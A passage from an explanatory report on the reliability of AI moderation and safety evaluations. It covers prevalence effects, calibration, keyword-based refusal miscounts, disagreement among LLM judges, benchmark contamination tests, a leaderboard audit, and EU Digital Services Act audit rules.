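Here p is prevalence and λ is how many false alarms one miss is worth. Applied to 1,000 posts, it gives:

| | 50% harmful, equal costs | 2.4% harmful, equal costs | 2.4% harmful, a miss costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 137 | 184 | 202 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 320 | 109 | 225 |
| Flagging nothing | 500 | 24 | 240 |

Qwen2.5-32B is the best choice on a balanced test. When harmful posts are as rare as they are among the random Bluesky posts, and misses and false alarms count equally, OLMo is better than Qwen, and flagging nothing is better still. Qwen becomes the best choice again when a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm. These are older, fairly small models, but the same reversal can happen with any models that make different kinds of error.

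The dedicated safety models in Hu's study had fewer false alarms on average than the general-purpose models, whereas Llama Guard 4 had more on Bluesky. But several of the safety models missed many harmful items. ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missed half. Hu's datasets include requests to AI models, which these safety models were built to screen, so good results there may not carry over to social media.

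Hu also measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. All six general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu corrected this with temperature scaling, which converts each probability to log-odds, divides by a number T and converts the result back to a probability. The best T ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. With T = 2.7, 99% confidence becomes about 85%, and with T = 9 it becomes 62%. Temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to between a third and a sixth of its original size. It changed none of the decisions, because dividing by T never moves a probability across 50%.

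Prevalence affects calibration too. Suppose a model is well calibrated on a test where half the posts are harmful, and it gives a post an 80% chance of being harmful. If only 2.4% of posts in the feed are harmful and the model otherwise behaves the same way, the true chance for a post with that score is about 9%. A platform therefore has to calibrate a model on its own traffic, or adjust for prevalence, before it can safely remove every post above a fixed score.

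A model's confidence can also help decide which posts people should check. When Hu set aside the least confident half of the items for human review, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8%. OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%, because it was often confident when it was wrong.

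## What makes audit evidence reliable: lessons from checking the evaluations

In June 2026, Nutfullin, Evgrafov and Namiot, three researchers at Lomonosov Moscow State University, published *When the Defense Writes the Refusal*, an audit of their own safety tests. Their software had counted 7,532 refusals among 28,000 answers that multimodal models gave to harmless questions about images, but the audit put the real number at about 138. That lowers the refusal rate for the same answers from 27% to about 0.5%. The fault lay in the audit evidence, meaning the inputs, outputs, scores and records that support a conclusion about a model.

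### Refusals that were really answers

The software searched each answer for words and phrases on a list and counted any match as a refusal. The list included the words "harmful", "unsafe" and "unethical". In many of the tests, the researchers had told the models to check each request for harmful, illegal or unethical content. The models often repeated those words and then answered normally, so an answer that began by calling the question "not harmful, illegal, or unethical" counted as a refusal. The phrase "I cannot determine" also counted as a refusal, even when a model only meant that it couldn't tell. The list also missed real refusals, with no match for 27 of 31 standard refusal messages.

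About 90% of the answers that the software wrongly flagged came from set-ups with one particular safety instruction. If the model refused equally often under two set-ups, but one made it repeat the word "unethical", the keyword count would show a large difference between them, and testing more questions would only make that false difference look more certain.

The researchers had used the same software on harmful requests, where a refusal counts as safe. Adding safety instructions raised the score in 27 of 32 comparisons. Some of those gains may be real, but the scores can't distinguish safer answers from answers that repeat the instruction.

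The corrected figure of 138 is also uncertain. It relies on one judge model, which saw only the first 1,500 characters of each answer and not the question. The judge labelled 580 answers twice and gave the same label 95.3% of the time, but the published percentages imply that it labelled only 3 answers as refusals both times and 27 as refusals just once. The true count could easily be a few times higher or lower than 138. It is very unlikely to be 50 times higher, because nearly all of the wrongly flagged answers from the worst set-ups matched the fixed wording of the instruction.

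### Missing images and unsaved answers

The archive also held results for seven sets of safety prompts, 9,000 prompts in all. Nutfullin and colleagues threw out three of the sets, or 4,180 prompts, because the models had not received the intended input:

- One set should have had 2,000 images, but images existed for only 360 of its prompts. When an image was missing, the software could send the text alone without reporting an error.
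- In another, the software drew the wrong version of each question into the image.
- The third should have used patterns optimised to mislead a model. The software drew random rectangles instead.

Three of the four remaining sets contained only text. That left 500 prompts with images, which is a small number for a study of multimodal models.

For those four sets, the researchers kept the total scores but not the matching answers, so nobody can mark the answers again. This matters because the software counted a blank answer as safe. Three Qwen models had returned only blanks when given the harmless questions in a format the safety tests also used. One of them, Qwen3-VL-32B, scored 99.8% on the surviving image set. Some of that score could come from blank answers, but the records don't show how many there were.

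The audit sorts results into three levels. A result is "input-valid" if the model received what the test intended, "output-bound" if the researchers kept each answer with its input, and "construct-validated" if they checked the scorer against independent judgements of meaning. The order matters because better scoring can't make up for an image the model never received. The four surviving sets reach only the first level, so their scores record how the software behaved but are little evidence of safety. Results from the harmless questions reach the second, which is enough for a rough refusal rate, and no result reaches the third.

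### Six judges and two kinds of harm

Judge models don't rely on matching single words, but they can be inconsistent in other ways. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, May 2026) compared six judges on 356 text prompts. Of these, 300 asked for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, hiring and visas. The other 56 concerned more obvious harms, including violence, extremism, self-harm and crime. GPT-4o mini responded to all the prompts, and Google Translate put the prompts and responses into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. The judges then answered six yes-or-no questions about each response.

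The table shows how far the six judges agreed with one another in English. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

| Question | Advice: matching verdicts | Advice: alpha | Violence and similar: matching verdicts | Violence and similar: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Is the response safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
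| Is it helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

The judges agreed on whether advice was safe no more often than they would have by chance. Much of the disagreement was about policy. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all, while the other judges rated most of it safe. A majority vote would produce a verdict, but it wouldn't show which policy is right.

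The judges did much better on violence, but the test was also easier. GPT-4o mini mostly refused those requests or gave standard disclaimers, and a refusal is easy to recognize as safe. The result is weak evidence that judges would agree about a response that explains an extremist meme.

The judges also differed in how consistent they were across languages. GPT-4o mini, which had also written the advice responses, gave every one the same safety verdict in all six languages. This was perfectly consistent, but a verdict that never changes doesn't distinguish safe advice from unsafe advice. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked a Hindi response unsafe because it lacked warnings but marked the English original safe, although the original lacked them too.

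On violence and similar harms, the judges' agreement about safety fell from an alpha of 0.60 in English to 0.42 in Telugu, even though about 90% of verdicts matched in both languages. Some of the differences could come from translation errors or random variation, because the researchers didn't ask the judges to mark identical text twice. At least one set of results looks like a copying mistake, since all twelve published figures for Farsi advice are identical to those for French.

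The study has no human labels, so it can show that the judges disagree but not which of them is right.

### OutSafe-Bench: weighting a panel of judges

If no single judge is reliable, one remedy is to combine several and give more weight to the better ones. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *OutSafe-Bench*, did this for a test of nine models on text, images, audio and video. Five judges rate each output for nine kinds of risk, and a method called FairScore takes a weighted average:

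panel score = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + w₅ × s₅

Here, s is a judge's score and w is the judge's weight, which depends on how accurately the judge classified items in two text-only safety benchmarks. The judges were about equally accurate, so their weights range only from 0.189 for GPT-4o mini to 0.206 for GPT-4o. If GPT-4o gave an output 8 and the other four judges each gave it 2, FairScore would be 3.23 and a plain average would be 3.20.

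The researchers compared the panel with human ratings of 936 items, but the main paper and the supplement to *OutSafe-Bench* report different results:

| Rank correlation with human ratings | Main paper | Supplement |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 0.559 | 0.421 |
| Plain average of the judges | 0.536 | 0.473 |
| FairScore | 0.568 | 0.506 |

FairScore comes first in both versions. But a plain average of five judges does worse than a single judge in the main paper and better in the supplement, so it is unclear whether using a panel helped. The gap between FairScore and the plain average is also too large to explain easily with weights this similar. According to both versions, the weights in this comparison came from the judges' correlation with human ratings, not from the method above. The experiment may therefore have used different weights from the published ones.

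All five judges were also among the nine models being ranked. Yan and colleagues argue that a judge's marks for its own answers don't need to be removed, because the weights limit each judge's influence, but the ranking is too close to rely on that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the lowest average risk, but it wasn't tested on audio and video, where most models scored worst. On the text and image parts, which all nine models took, the average risk is 0.67 for GPT-4o, 0.74 for Claude and 0.75 for Qwen. Qwen isn't a judge, so if Claude had marked its own answers just 0.02 points too low, that would account for its lead over Qwen.

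The largest problem is what the judges rated, and better weights would not fix it. In the image test, each model described a picture, and the judges rated the description without seeing the picture. A model that accurately described a violent scene could get a worse score than one that overlooked the violence. In the audio test, the GPT models only transcribed the clips, so an exact transcript of hate speech could worsen their scores. The method can therefore reward mistakes when it is used to measure whether models understand harmful content, though it may be a reasonable way to find unsafe-sounding text.

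The judges could agree perfectly and still be wrong, as in MemeArena. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will often disagree, but a majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, they will always agree, and the vote will be right only 80% of the time. High agreement can therefore be a sign of shared errors, and the only way to find out is to check the judges against an outside standard, such as careful human labels.

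### What contamination tests can detect

A correct score can mislead if the model's training data included the benchmark. Contamination tests usually look for signs of this, such as the model assigning unusually high probability to the wording of a benchmark item. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, August 2026) examines how to interpret a negative result, which may mean that the benchmark is clean or that the test is too weak to detect contamination.

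The strength of a test depends on three things: how many items it checks, what share of them the model has seen, and how differently the model behaves on seen and unseen items. For an 80% chance of detecting contamination, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the approximate number of items is

items needed ≈ (2.49 / (share seen × signal))²

The signal is the average difference between seen and unseen items, measured in standard deviations. With a signal of 0.5, an auditor would need about 620 items to detect contamination if the model had seen 20% of the benchmark, and about 9,900 if it had seen 5%. The competition set of the Hateful Memes Challenge has only 2,000 memes. If a contamination test for memes had the same signal, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a leak of about 220 of them but would probably miss a leak of fewer than about 150.

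Even that is optimistic. When the researchers tried the formula on small samples in nine cases that met their conditions, it typically recommended only 59% of the required number of items. Simulating the planned test in advance gave safer estimates.

The type of leak matters too. Shihab and colleagues gave a small language model extra training that included 200 reading questions, each repeated four times, and compared it with a copy that hadn't seen them. Averaged over five runs, the signal was:

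- 1.01 for exact copies of the questions and answers;
- 0.70 for paraphrases;
- 0.44 for copies with the words shuffled;
- −0.01 for the answers alone, which is no signal.

A model might similarly have read a published explanation of a hateful meme without seeing the meme itself. That could raise its benchmark score without these methods detecting it.

A positive result can also be wrong. In the researchers' first six cases, the seen and unseen texts came from different sources, and a simple classifier could tell them apart without using the model. A contamination test might therefore be detecting only a difference in subject or style. Shihab and colleagues also cite a study of 25 models in which contamination tests were correct in just 201 of 335 audits.

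All of this work used text and required access to the probabilities a model assigns to words. It also required items the model had definitely seen and similar ones it hadn't. People outside the company that made a closed model rarely have either, so they usually can't tell how much of a benchmark leaked or how large a leak their test could have missed.

### An audit of agent leaderboards

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, October 2026) shows how to draw useful conclusions despite these limits. It audits a leaderboard that ranks AI agents on tasks such as programming, web browsing and customer service, but the same procedure would work for moderation tests.

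The researchers first separated three ways that answers can leak. A model may see them in training, an agent may find them online during the test, or the testing software may reveal them by accident. For each of nine benchmark set-ups, they rated each route as open, partly open, closed or unknown. They called a route closed only if they had complete evidence that no answers could leak through it, so a missing record counted as unknown.

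None of the 27 ratings was "closed". The researchers confirmed leaks in only four set-ups, all through the testing software, one of them in an older version. Separating possible leaks from confirmed ones prevents auditors from calling a benchmark clean because nobody found a leak, or contaminated because a leak was possible. But the ratings involved a good deal of judgement. Before discussing their differences, the two raters agreed on 90 of 117 detailed questions but on only four of the nine decisions about actual leaks.

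Then they tested whether models did suspiciously well on one of the benchmarks, a set of real software bugs. They paired each of 199 benchmark tasks with a similar bug from the same project that wasn't in the benchmark, and asked models which file needed fixing. The description already named the file in nearly a third of the benchmark tasks and 29% of the comparison tasks. They dropped any pair in which either description revealed the answer, which left 100 pairs after one further exclusion.

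GPT-4.1 included a correct file in its three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the comparison tasks. The ten-point gap suggests memorisation, but its 95% interval ran from −3 to +23. Yang and colleagues could only call the result inconclusive, because the comparison tasks were also public and the models might have seen them too.

The researchers also planned to measure how often models reproduced the official fix from memory. When two people checked a sample of answers by hand, they found five that reproduced part of a fix. The automatic scorer had caught only one of these, and its other two hits were false. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from this part of the study. Without the check, they might have mistaken the scorer's failure to detect fixes for evidence that models rarely reproduce them.

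For a hateful meme benchmark, the equivalent would be to pair each meme with a new one that uses the same format and attacks the same group, then have the same annotators label both without knowing which is new. If the new memes appeared after the model's training ended, they would be a better comparison than the public bugs were.

### Eight properties and how to check them

The failures in these audits point to eight properties that audit evidence needs. Each has a fairly simple check:

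| Property | One concrete check |
|---|---|
| A stated construct | Score a blank answer, a refusal and an accurate explanation of a hateful meme. If the explanation doesn't get the best mark, the test isn't measuring understanding. |
| Verified inputs | Open 50 random requests exactly as the model received them, and compare the images with the originals. |
| Saved outputs | Have someone outside the team recalculate the published score from the stored answers. |
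| A validated scorer | Have two people mark a random sample from every condition, without seeing the scorer's marks, and report misses and false alarms for each condition. |
| Known contamination risk | Compare the score with one on similar items that appeared after the model's training ended. |
| Reported uncertainty | Give a 95% interval for every difference that a conclusion depends on. |
| Repeatability | Run the same test three times with nothing changed, and report how many verdicts differ. |
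| Independence of judge from contestant | Recalculate the ranking without each judge's marks for models from its own family. |

The checks on inputs and outputs should come first because they take little effort and a failure there makes the other checks pointless. In one set of prompts in Nutfullin and colleagues' archive, more than four fifths had no image, and opening 50 requests would almost certainly have exposed the problem.

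A sample used to validate a scorer must contain enough examples of what the scorer is meant to detect. In the leaderboard audit, the scorer caught one of GPT-4.1's three reproduced fixes, which is compatible with a true detection rate from 1% to 91%. If it had caught 40 of 50, the range would have been 66% to 90%. Any errors in the labels used for validation also carry over to the scorer. Saved outputs need to include refusals and blank answers, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model understood the content.

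*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar standards. Every score should have a confidence interval and a record that lets others trace and reproduce it. The framework marks a result "not applicable" instead of zero when a model type has no suitable test for a property, and it discards a benchmark once its contamination reaches 0.40.

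That last rule is too lenient if the number is the share of items a model has seen. A model that has memorised 39% of a test and gets 60% of the rest right would score 76%, and the benchmark would still count. The rule is also hard to apply to closed models, because outsiders usually can't measure that share.

### What counts as evidence under EU law

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), online services that at least 10% of the EU's population visits each month must already hire an independent auditor every year. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the EU added the chatbot ChatGPT to this group in August 2026, as a search engine. Under the audit rules, its first report should be due around the end of 2027.

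*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) defines audit evidence as any information an auditing organisation uses to support its audit findings, conclusions and opinion, which can include documents, databases, interviews and tests. This definition is much too broad for a model evaluation. It includes an interview with an engineer, for example, which can't show what a model did with a particular post.

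The law requires this evidence to be relevant and sufficient for the conclusion, and reliable in the auditor's professional judgement. The goal is a "high but not absolute" level of confidence. There is no required error rate for a scorer and no minimum number of human checks.

In some ways, the rules are stricter than common research practice. Auditors have to design their methods before they start and report any later changes. They must justify how they select a sample and how large it is, and the company may not interfere with the sample. If they can't reach a conclusion with enough confidence, they have to explain why, much as the leaderboard audit reported "unknown".

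The rules on testing are less firm. Auditors must test a company's internal controls, but need to test an algorithm's compliance directly only if they have reasonable doubts or consider it necessary. The introduction to the regulation recommends testing algorithmic systems, including through independent checks of accuracy figures and adversarial testing, and specifically mentions content moderation. An auditor who followed these recommendations could meet most of the eight properties above, but one who relied mainly on documents might still comply with the regulation.

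Auditors seem to have favoured documents in the first audits. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines audit reports from late 2024 on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors mostly used methods from financial auditing, such as inspecting records, interviewing staff and watching a procedure. They treated the same legal requirement in quite different ways. The paper covers rules on advertising, children and recommendations, so its findings may not apply to the moderation parts of the audits.

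An example from Solarova and colleagues shows why a system's description of itself is weak evidence. Earlier researchers had set up TikTok accounts that never commented on anything, but TikTok still explained 34% of the videos it showed them with the words "You commented on similar videos". An auditor who checked only that each video had an explanation would have missed that these explanations were false. Solarova and colleagues recommend simulating users and recording what the system does, which is close to how researchers test models. They also warn that very detailed rules could become too rigid for different platforms and changing algorithms.

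Independence is also a problem here, because the platforms choose and pay their auditors. The law bars auditors with certain conflicts of interest, but a firm that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Publishing the reports allows some outside scrutiny. A new round came out in late 2026, and Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, describe the documents as "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand". Their outlet has built a searchable library of them.

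### Publishing tests or keeping them secret

Mistakes in an evaluation are easier to find when its data and results are public. Researchers found wrong labels in the Hateful Memes dataset because Facebook had released the memes, and readers can spot the contradictions in OutSafe-Bench because its results are public. If only a test's owners can see it, everyone else has to trust them to catch such errors.

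But a public test becomes less useful as its answers spread. When Yang and colleagues ran 40 web searches for tasks from the software benchmark, seven led directly to the official solution and another 23 to part of it. A public moderation test also lets people who want to evade moderation study which posts a model misses. A collection of successful harmful prompts helps anyone who wants harmful answers, and publishing thousands of hateful memes puts them back into circulation.

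Keeping a benchmark private protects it only partly. Many test memes come from public websites, so a model may have seen them already, and only the labels and the choice of memes are secret. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the items to the company that runs it.

A reasonable compromise is to publish almost everything except the full set of memes. Researchers could release the policy, the annotators' instructions, the scoring software, a small sample of memes, and the labels and scores for every meme, with each meme identified only by a code number. Approved auditors could see the memes and the models' answers under an agreement not to share them. The DSA already has a category of "vetted researchers", which could serve as a starting point.

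The owners could also publish a hash of each hidden file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. This would let auditors confirm that they had received the same memes the models saw. It wouldn't show that the labels were right, so several independent groups would still need access. Each year, the owners could replace some items and release the retired ones to researchers, except any that would be dangerous to share.
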